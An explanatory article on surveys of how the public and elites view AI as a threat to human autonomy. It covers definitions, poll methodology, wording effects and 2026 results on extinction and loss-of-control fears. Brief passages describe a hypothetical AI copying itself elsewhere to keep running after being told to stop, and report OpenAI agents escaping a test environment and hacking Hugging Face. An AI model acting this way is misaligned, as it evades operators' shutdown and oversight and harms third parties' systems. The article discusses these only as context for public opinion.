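# How elites and the public see AI as a threat to human autonomy

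## What is a threat to human autonomy, and whose views are at issue?

Human autonomy is people's ability to use their own judgement to make the decisions that shape their lives. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects many of those decisions. It selects what people read, helps them write, and helps banks, clinics and courts make decisions about them. Pollsters and academics have asked the public, AI researchers, officials and the heads of AI companies how much this worries them. The answers are hard to compare because "AI taking control" can mean an app that steers its user's choices, a court that lets a program judge a defendant, or a machine that nobody can turn off.

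Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with several parts in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are her own, rather than the product of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on her choices. Both depend on competence, which is the understanding, planning and self-control needed to make a decision. AI can damage one part without affecting another. Someone deceived by a chatbot may lose some authenticity because her motives are no longer fully her own, even though she is still free to act on them. When a bank's software rejects a man's loan application, it limits his agency without changing what he wants.

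### Three different threats

A recommendation feed is an everyday example of **AI shaping a person's own choices**. The app ranks videos or posts by what it predicts will hold a user's attention, she picks something near the top, and her pick becomes data for the next ranking. The concern is that, although nobody forces her to watch anything, her tastes and habits of thought drift without her noticing. There is some early evidence of such drift with newer tools. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. In another, clinicians' unaided ability to detect tumours was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. However, *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), a paper on machine-learning decision systems, discusses the philosopher Noggle's argument that even manipulation,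 which most people think subverts free choice, may sometimes improve it.

**Institutions letting AI decide about people** can threaten autonomy even when those people have never used AI and their own judgement is unimpaired. For example, if a parole board relies on a program that scores each prisoner's risk of reoffending, a prisoner may lose the chance to put his case to someone who weighs it, and to learn why he was refused. Parole boards had power over prisoners before they used software, so the threat comes from losing this human consideration and explanation. The software company Palantir says that AI should assist human decisions and not replace them, so that someone stays morally answerable. Its ethics statement appears in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks.

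Another threat is **loss of control**, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. For example, a program that manages a company's computers might copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running there after its operators order it to stop. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require systems that can undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and operate in a setting that gives them the access they need.

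Specialists do not agree on where loss of control begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no common one. Several require that people have no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition that includes any system that deviates from its designers' rules. Read literally, this covers many ordinary software faults. Stix and colleagues propose a scale, from a "deviation" that people contain fairly easily to a "strict" loss of control, their term for permanent events of the utmost severity, such as human extinction. A poll respondent who hears the phrase "losing control of AI" could be thinking of any point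 on that scale.

A person can fear AI loan decisions and dismiss a machine takeover without contradicting themselves. The first fear requires only a careless bank and today's software, while the second depends on a forecast that machines will become much more capable. A person can also reasonably trust a risk score over a tired parole board and still dread a system that no one can switch off.

Questionnaires and definitions often blur these differences. *Unmitigated?* defines "loss of human agency and autonomy" to include the delegation of key decisions, the feeling of disempowerment and the weakening of people's minds. Its examples include a Salesforce warning about emails that a sales manager never approved. *Scary Robots*, a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, put over-reliance on machines in the same item as the replacement of humans in jobs, relationships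 and socialising, so a respondent afraid of unemployment and one afraid of dependence had to give the same answer. The researchers acknowledged that this item overlapped with another about preferring AI company to human company, and warned that this might have made the responses to both less clear.

The boundaries between threats to autonomy are also blurry in practice. Bengio and colleagues separate "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops the passive version into a full scenario. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and thought, so as AI replaces that work, institutions come under less pressure to serve people. This requires no hostile machine or sudden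 takeover, but it does seem to require steady technical progress, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds throughout this literature.

People in that world might have lost control even if every AI system still had a working off switch. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual definitions of losing control of AI miss such cases because they concern control *over machines*. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook and so stays hungry. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system.

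### AI acting against people, and people using AI against each other

A government could use an AI that obeys its every order to watch citizens and punish dissent. The citizens would lose much of their autonomy, but this would not be a loss of control in the usual sense, because the government would still control the AI. This is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to harm or dominate others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which the AI itself acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and from two other categories, honest mistakes and structural risks.

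The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants is also more useful to an owner who wants to do harm. They think methods that avoid this trade-off are possible in principle. Still, a respondent who wants AI "under human control" has not said which humans should control it. Chin and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control.

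Some cases belong to both categories. A person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI deserves fewer restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that humans could lose control through deliberate decisions to release highly independent systems. People would then have caused the loss of control, even if no one ordered it.

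Cave and colleagues' survey suggests that the public may treat the two dangers differently. More respondents thought it likely that AI would strengthen "our military power" (42%) than that computers would become "more powerful than us" (30%), but more were concerned about the second (45%) than the first (34%). The comparison is rough because "our" suggests the forces of the respondent's own country rather than an enemy's.

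### Superintelligence and existential risk

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, though published definitions vary. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organised a public call to prohibit its development. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) set a higher threshold, defining it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". Neither the feed nor the parole score requires superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose degrees of control to AI far below that level.

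A single sentence in the release also lists economic disempowerment, lost freedoms, the erosion of human control and possible extinction. Someone could endorse the call out of concern about just one of them.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The broader concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts a risk as existential if it could wipe out Earth's intelligent life prematurely or permanently ruin most of that life's chances of a desirable future. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential ("permanent stagnation"), reaches it in a form that is bad beyond repair ("flawed realization"), or reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them ("subsequent ruination").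 In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives another reason not to equate catastrophe with extinction: humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would lie in dying out early.

The hard case is one in which humanity survives but no longer decides anything. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that this outcome is an existential risk however comfortable people are, because no reward makes up for living under another's control. It draws a comparison with slave owners in the American South, who defended slavery by pointing to slaves who seemed happy. A reader who cares only about how well lives go might not accept this argument, and Bostrom notes that the seriousness of any risk depends on a standard of value. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.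 A poll only about extinction will also miss respondents who expect humanity to survive without a say.

### Who the elites are

Elites are groups with unusual influence over AI or its rules: company leaders, researchers, officials, security professionals and business executives. "AI leaders" is a narrower term for the heads and most prominent scientists of the companies that build advanced AI. These groups differ in what they know, what they want and what kind of power they hold, so it would be misleading to group them all as "experts" and contrast them with "the public".

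Bengio and colleagues point out that developers' information about their own systems remains largely proprietary, and that commercial considerations make it hard to share. Developers also face competitive pressure to release products quickly. So the people who know the most about a new system also have the largest financial stake in it, while an official who can write binding rules may have to rely on what the company chooses to disclose. An academic may understand the technology well but lack the company's data and the official's authority. The executive who buys AI for an insurance firm may know less about it than any of them, yet decides how many claims it will handle. Asked why they felt unable to influence AI, some members of the public surveyed by Cave and colleagues blamed big business, others remote scientists, and others government, though several thought governments too weak to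 rein in the developers.

When a survey pools such groups, its results depend on how many people from each group respond. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) combined the answers of innovators, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists. If 80% of researchers and 30% of executives expected people to lose control of AI, a sample with two researchers for every executive would yield 63%, while one with two executives for every researcher would yield 47%. The signatories of the superintelligence statement are an even broader mix, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry. The list is good evidence that the worry crosses political lines, but poor evidence of what officials or researchers as a group believe, because only those who agreed had a reason to sign.

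### A perception of risk is not the risk

All of these people, including the best informed, report perceptions of risk, meaning what they believe or feel about a danger. The risk itself is how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. Bostrom uses a cave to illustrate something between perception and actual risk. Even an empty cave is unsafe for a walker who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, because her evidence gives her reason to stay out. Her actual belief may match neither the facts nor the caution her evidence warrants. Opinion surveys measure perceptions, so a survey in which 60% of walkers feared a lion would not show a 60% chance that the cave held one.

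Experts have no settled estimate of the threat from AI that could show whether the public is right or wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Cave and colleagues concede that what counts as an extreme view of AI depends on one's own position. Beliefs about AI have consequences even when they are inaccurate. In the same paper, Cave and colleagues warn that exaggerated fear could keep useful systems such as better medical diagnosis out of use, and that misplaced trust has already exposed people to manipulation and loss of autonomy.

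## How are these perceptions measured, and how far does the answer depend on the question?

The share of Americans who say they fear losing control of AI can vary with whom pollsters ask and how they word the question. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed research mainly from North America and Europe and warned that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling methods and timing. Two polls that seem to contradict each other may both be accurate, because they asked different people or different questions.

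### Whom to ask

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) draws its sample by generating landline and mobile numbers at random, which live interviewers then call, so people cannot volunteer to take part. Quinnipiac's *Frequently Asked Questions* page borrows an analogy from George Gallup, a pioneer of polling, who said that one spoonful is enough to know how a pot of soup tastes. This only works if the soup has been stirred, and random selection is the equivalent of stirring in a poll.

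Pew Research Center (2026) uses a standing panel whose members it recruited at random. In June 2026 it surveyed 3,488 adults, most online and some by phone. For years it also gave tablets and data plans to panel members who had no internet at home. Including them matters in a survey about AI because people who are rarely online may see the technology differently. Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank that studies AI risk among other causes, found in an April 2023 survey that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI than frequent ones.

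That survey used an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) ran another on the same website, Prolific, and paid each participant £0.60 for about four minutes' work. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", to avoid attracting too many people with a special interest in AI. The researchers then estimated how answers varied with age, sex, education, income, party and other traits, and weighted the estimates to match the US population. This method can correct for a surplus of young graduates, but not for an unmeasured trait that makes people both join survey websites and hold unusual views about AI. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that some such biases may remain.

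A canvass collects answers from invited people who aren't meant to represent a wider group. *The Future of Human Agency*, Anderson and Rainie's canvass of technology experts, is an example. A canvass can show which arguments well-informed people make, and sometimes reveals a worry that no pollster had thought to ask about, but it can't show what share of experts hold each view.

An opt-in panel's estimate for the whole country is only as good as its weighting, but the panel works well for experiments. If a researcher randomly gives half the panel one wording and the other half another, a difference in the two halves' answers shows that wording matters for those people, even if they are not typical Americans.

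### What the margin of error covers

Suppose that a poll interviews 1,202 adults and half of them say yes. If chance alone decided who those adults were, the usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence would give:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,202) ≈ 0.028, or about ±2.8 percentage points.

If the pollster drew many fresh samples, about 95 in every 100 would give a result within 2.8 points of the true population figure.

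Quinnipiac's September 2026 AI poll had 1,202 respondents and a published margin of error of ±3.5 points, according to figures reprinted in Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about ±2.8 points. The difference comes mainly from weighting. If young men rarely answer the phone, the pollster may count each young man who does answer as two people. This makes the sample resemble the country, but it also lets a few individuals sway the result. The resulting increase in variance is called the design effect. The margin grows with its square root, so the design effect here is (3.5 ÷ 2.83)², or about 1.5. The 1,202 interviews were therefore about as informative as 785 from a simple random sample.

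Some pollsters publish the design effect, which lets readers check the margin of error. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for its survey of 1,320 adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±2.7 points, and multiplying by the square root of 1.67 gives about ±3.5, in line with the published ±3.48. Older polls may have looked more precise than they were. Quinnipiac University Poll stated in 2016 that its margins did not include the design effect, but its 2026 margins do.

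All these figures apply to one percentage in one poll. A change between two polls has a larger margin, because chance affects both. If each poll has a margin of about 3.5 points, an apparent rise of 4 points in public fear may be due to chance. The margin also covers only the error that comes from random selection. It does not account for the error that arises if the people who hung up were less worried than those who stayed on the line, or if respondents misunderstood the question.

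A margin of error doesn't apply to a canvass of experts, because the formula estimates how much results would vary across repeated random samples, and a canvass doesn't use a random sample. If 10,000 invited experts replied, the formula would still give about ±1 point, but that figure would be meaningless because the experts who didn't reply might disagree with all those who did.

Opt-in panels do not strictly support a margin of error either, though many pollsters print one anyway. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, gives a margin of 4.2% for 1,007 likely voters from web panels. Narrative Strategies (2026) is more careful, noting that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" to its opt-in sample of 1,033 voters and giving ±3.0 points as a comparable estimate, adjusted for weighting. That estimate is still generous, since an unweighted random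 sample of that size would have the same margin.

### Five ways to ask about a threat

Pollsters often ask people how concerned they are about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The words "could potentially" make it easy to report concern, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned. The question also raises the danger with people who may never have thought about it, and they give up nothing by saying they are concerned.

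The word "concerned" can also mean several things. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might have been reporting how likely they thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. In its own April survey, it therefore asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. Dreksler and colleagues similarly distinguish between what people think, feel and do, and found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI cover only what people think.

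A questionnaire can also ask people whether they agree with a statement. This format is prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness, haste or the lack of a firm view. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 64.4% agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 65.9% agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. A person can sincerely believe both, but a pollster who had asked about only one could have reported either a fearful public or an enthusiastic one, depending on the statement chosen.

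Acquiescence does not explain everything, though. Only 39.7% of the same respondents agreed that AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), about 61% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, while 59% disagreed that it was having a positive impact on society. Habitual agreement alone would have led people to agree with both statements.

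A forced choice avoids the problem by making people pick between two answers. Quinnipiac asked whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52% chose people while 33% chose agents. The margin of error on that 19-point gap is about 6 points, so the order is not in doubt. But the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone terrified of both dangers, and only slightly more of human misuse, gives the same answer as someone who thinks autonomous agents are a fantasy. The order of the options can also affect the answers, which is why Pew rotates them.

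The result also depends on what the pollster offers as the alternative. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, describes a survey that made voters choose which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy, but the essay doesn't give the percentages or the exact wording of the question, so it isn't clear how strongly. It also argues that the two worries go together, because a worker who fears for her job may be asking who will control what she does and produces. If so, some of the voters who picked the economy were also worried about their autonomy, meaning their say over their own working lives.

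Ranking extends the forced choice to a longer list. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, another think tank, had YouGov ask 1,000 US voters to rank their concerns about AI, including job loss, national security, bias, transparency and "killer computers". More than a third put job loss first, and the center concluded that the public was not primarily worried about machines gaining control. That is a fair summary of the ranking, but if respondents saw the phrase "killer computers", some may have passed over it because it sounded like a film. Counting first choices also reveals little about lower-ranked concerns, since a danger that everyone ranks second would receive no first choices.

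Even when a survey asks for a number, the result depends on how the answers are summarized. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. Five people who answered 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73% would produce the same three figures, though none of them put the chance at 26%.

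People also find small probabilities hard to express. Some say "50%" to signal they have no idea, and a few such answers can raise the mean considerably. Rethink Priorities cautioned that respondents may not grasp what their percentages imply, and critics make related objections to asking AI researchers for probabilities.

Scales that use words instead of numbers avoid false precision, but the headline result can depend on which answers are added together. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The article's "more than half" depends on including the moderate group, although someone who sees a moderate risk may well expect humanity to survive.

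### What small changes in wording can do

The surveys of early 2023 are unusually useful for testing how much answers depend on the question, because several organisations asked about the same topics within a few months. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time frame, 17% said very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities specified time frames, and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

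People's general outlook on AI varied even more between polls. Monmouth University found that just 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind. It also offered fewer answers, and 46% of people chose an equal balance of good and harm. Only 19% chose that answer in the Rethink Priorities poll, which included gradations such as a little more good than harm. Rethink Priorities could not tell which difference between the polls had mattered most.

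Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked very similar questions about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities found 70%. The gap is probably due more to differences in who answered, how the pollsters reached them, or what was in the news than to the wording.

### Why 59% and 4% can both be true

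In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by many prominent AI researchers and executives. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults about the statement and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It also asked whether respondents *supported* the statement, and 58% did.

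Yet in the think tank's April survey, when people had to name the single most likely cause of human extinction, only an estimated 4% chose AI. Nuclear war got 42%, and climate change and an asteroid impact also ranked above AI. Both surveys could still be accurate, and Americans could have meant it when they agreed with the statement, because the April question recorded only the cause each person thought most likely.

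Neither conclusion follows, because the same person can consistently give both answers. A woman might think that nuclear war has a 10% chance of ending humanity this century and AI a 5% chance. She would name nuclear war as the most likely cause, but she would also agree that AI should be a global priority, because a 5% chance of extinction is worth a great deal of effort to prevent. The April question let her choose only one danger, while she could agree with the statement and still endorse as many other priorities as she liked.

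The same applies to pandemics. Only 8% of Americans named a pandemic as the most likely cause of extinction, but few people would conclude that the other 92% thought pandemics were unimportant. The statement used pandemics as an example of an obvious priority.

Even if everyone who named AI as the most likely cause also agreed with the statement, they would make up only about 7% of those who agreed. So the 59% figure doesn't measure how many people saw AI as the greatest danger facing humanity. People's tendency to agree with survey statements, and this statement's famous backers, may also have raised the figure somewhat. The two surveys used different samples seven weeks apart, while public debate about AI was growing, so it would be unwise to compare their results to the exact percentage point.

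Disagreement with the statement is just as easy to misread. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the researchers recruited 1,101 new respondents and asked them to explain their answers. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with one person coding the comments and a second checking them. (Academics who code the public statements of AI company leaders have to make similar judgements.)

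The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement, given by 36% of dissenters, was that other problems mattered more. Many thought the comparison with nuclear war was excessive, and many brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Younger dissenters gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% to 27.8%). Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, though some of them feared it in other ways. One thought governments using AI on their own citizens were a much greater danger than a rogue AI. A further 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. One of them said that humanity was still here 39 years after they wrote a 1984 paper about how AI would destroy it.

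Only 8.8% of those who rejected the statement, about 30 people, said that AI would remain under human control. One asked why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". The same share mentioned AI's benefits, and 5% thought it could not cause harm because it lacked feelings, intelligence or independence. Most objected instead to the comparison, the timing or the word "extinction".

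The sample was small and unweighted, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to public opinion. People also do not always know why they hold a view. Someone who dislikes alarming talk in general may write that climate change is more urgent because that sounds like a better reason.

### Concern is not priority

More recent polls show the same gap between fearing AI and wanting politicians to deal with it first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. While 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Most of the voters who named AI therefore did not think extinction likely, and were presumably concerned about something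 else, such as jobs.

Voters can care about AI without naming it as a top issue, because they have to choose between AI and expenses they face now, such as rent and hospital bills. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 45% of likely voters named the cost of living as the biggest or second biggest issue facing the country *today*, while 4% named AI. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe in 2060 could honestly leave AI out of their answer. Still, the order is similar when voters can express concern about every issue at once. Fox News reported that voters' concern about AI had risen but remained far below their concern about inflation (86% extremely or very concerned) and healthcare (81%).

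Another explanation, from Jain, is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some voters may also have had no view on AI and extinction until a pollster asked. Rethink Priorities worried in 2023 that its questions might produce "pseudo-opinions" of this kind, because the subject was new to most respondents. A top-issue question is less likely to do so, since people have to pick AI from a list of competing problems, but it will also miss a real fear that a respondent ranks third.

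### When the sponsor has a cause

Many polls about AI come from organisations that favour or oppose action on it. A sponsor can give a skewed picture without inventing answers, by asking only about the dangers, mentioning only one side's experts, or publicising the most striking of twenty results. Someone who has only the press release can't tell whether this has happened.

The best protection against misleading questions is a topline, a document that gives every question in full with the share choosing each answer. Puck's topline shows the order in which voters saw the questions, who received each one, and where the software shuffled the options. Readers can check that the AI questions did not come straight after several alarming ones. The topline also shows that 23% were unsure whether AI would do humanity more harm or good, and a less careful poll might have pushed these voters to pick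 a side.

Comparing rival framings of the same issue also helps. In early 2023 YouGov tested three descriptions of a proposed pause on some AI research, and 58% to 61% supported it. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities worried that this might push people towards yes, so it wrote only that "some" leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. In its poll, 51% supported the pause and 25% opposed it. The more neutral wording may have lowered support by several points, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. The AI Policy Institute has also tested competing framings in its polls.

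Rethink Priorities has its own interest in the subject. Its report on the dissenters includes advice on how to communicate AI risk, and it kept the results of three questions from the June survey for private analysis. But it disclosed that it had withheld them, and it published the 4% figure and the low levels of daily worry, which don't help people trying to raise the alarm. It therefore deserves more trust than a sponsor that reports only convenient results.

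Other attempts to show that a survey is fair are less convincing. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, defends the institute's survey of voters by publishing respondents' comments, which were overwhelmingly hostile to AI. It argues that the survey could not have been biased against AI companies, because respondents seemed to think it favoured those companies. But people who hate AI may find even a neutral question too favourable to it, so their complaints are weak evidence about the wording.

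## What do Americans think about losing control of advanced AI?

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, five national polls asked Americans about the dangers of advanced AI, which were then in the news. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had breached the websites of companies, research institutions and government agencies in the preceding months. In July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns.

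Majorities in all five polls gave worried answers. But some of the questions were about extinction, some about control and some about AI in general, and the headlines tended not to distinguish between them.

### How many expect AI to end humanity?

Politico commissioned the poll behind the most alarming headlines. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September. Politico wrote that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described this result as fear, but Public First had asked how big the risk was, which people can answer without being afraid. The 63% also includes the 26% who saw only a moderate risk, and without them the total is 37%.

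Two other pollsters found similar shares of people with strong views. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a probability panel on 9–13 October, and 33% said the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC's report, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73% in the headline. The three questions don't measure quite the same belief, but the similar results suggest that roughly a third of American adults take the prospect seriously, and that another quarter to a third will express some worry if the question allows a mild enough answer.

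Smaller shares of Americans agreed with more strongly worded questions. In the survey that Jain described, 27% of registered voters thought in early summer that extinction from AI was likely. In March 2026 YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and 41% were, including 14% who were very concerned. "Will cause" is stronger than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten", which probably explains part of the gap between 41% and 73%. But YouGov also asked about technology in general, and did so before the summer's incidents.

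Some respondents who feared extinction from AI may have been thinking of misuse rather than loss of control, such as terrorists building a virus with AI's help.

### What people say about control itself

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

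This goal is hard to disagree with, and even people who consider a machine takeover absurd may want the government to prevent one. So the 80% reflects support for a goal more than fear of a takeover, and it is most informative when compared with support for the other goals on the list. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, but only about half wanted it to prioritise promoting innovation, and slightly fewer competing with China. President Trump's main argument against slowing AI down is that China would gain an advantage, so he is appealing to a goal that far fewer Americans rate highly.

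In a Quinnipiac poll of US adults on 24–27 September, 52% were more concerned about human misuse of AI and 33% about autonomous agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse, but the question made people choose between the two and didn't measure how strongly they felt about either. The third who chose agents is still a strikingly large share, given that misuse includes anything terrorists, criminals or dictators might do with AI.

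CBS News asked the autumn question closest to loss of control. Its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even this question covers more than strict loss of control, because a model could act on its own, do some damage and then obey an order to stop.

The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results are hard to combine into one policy. Eight in ten Americans want humans to control AI, but about half fear the humans more than the AI. Independent safety standards might help with both dangers, and 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet them even if this slowed development. Even more, 91%, thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI, a term that could cover many different policies.

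### Slower, or stopped?

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The response people favour depends on the options they are given. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. In Politico's poll, which had no middle option, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and, according to The Blaze, 22% didn't know. Some who backed the pause would probably have settled for a slowdown. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

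People can think AI is developing too fast without worrying about control, and vice versa. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy because they would no longer research things for themselves. That is a worry about autonomy, but she said the speed of development didn't really bother her.

### What two campaigning organisations found

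AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026. It asked them to agree or disagree with three statements about control:

- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed, 6% disagreed).
- Losing control of increasingly powerful AI is a serious risk, and Congress should make sure someone tackles it (84% agreed, 7% disagreed).
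- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control (82% agreed, 8% disagreed).

Only the statement about Congress describes how serious the danger is, but it also includes a demand for legislation, so voters who agree with only one part cannot say so. The off-switch statement mentions no cost, and the institute acknowledges that it specified no mechanism. Such a switch might cut the power to a data centre, block customers' access to a model or disable specialised chips, and these methods would differ greatly in price and reliability. Because agreeing with any of the three statements counts as favouring control, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would inflate all three results.

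The survey's forced choices avoid that problem. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and a formal review like the one for new drugs to a less strict process by 68% to 20%. The largest majority, 78% to 8%, chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation. The wording favored the standards, because the no-regulation option made users solely responsible for illegal activity, and few opponents of regulation would state their position so starkly. The standards also covered both bioweapons and AI that evades human control, so voters worried about only one of these still had a reason to choose them.

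Support for federal oversight was lowest, at 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, but majorities favoured oversight in all eight questions. The institute presents the range from 59% to 78% as evidence that support survives changes in wording. However, the questions also covered different policies, such as drug-style review and national-security testing, and a voter might want one but not the other. The 19-point range therefore mixes the effect of wording with real differences in preference.

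In the same survey, support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's swung much more. It was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Campaigners could therefore accurately cite the survey to show either majority or minority support for a ban among voters.

The AI Policy Institute calls its work independent research, but it is an advocacy group. It argues in its report that voters want binding rules rather than a ban or no restrictions on companies, and it chose the alternatives that produced this result. To its credit, it published the full wording of every question and states in its web summary that the size of the majority depends on the question.

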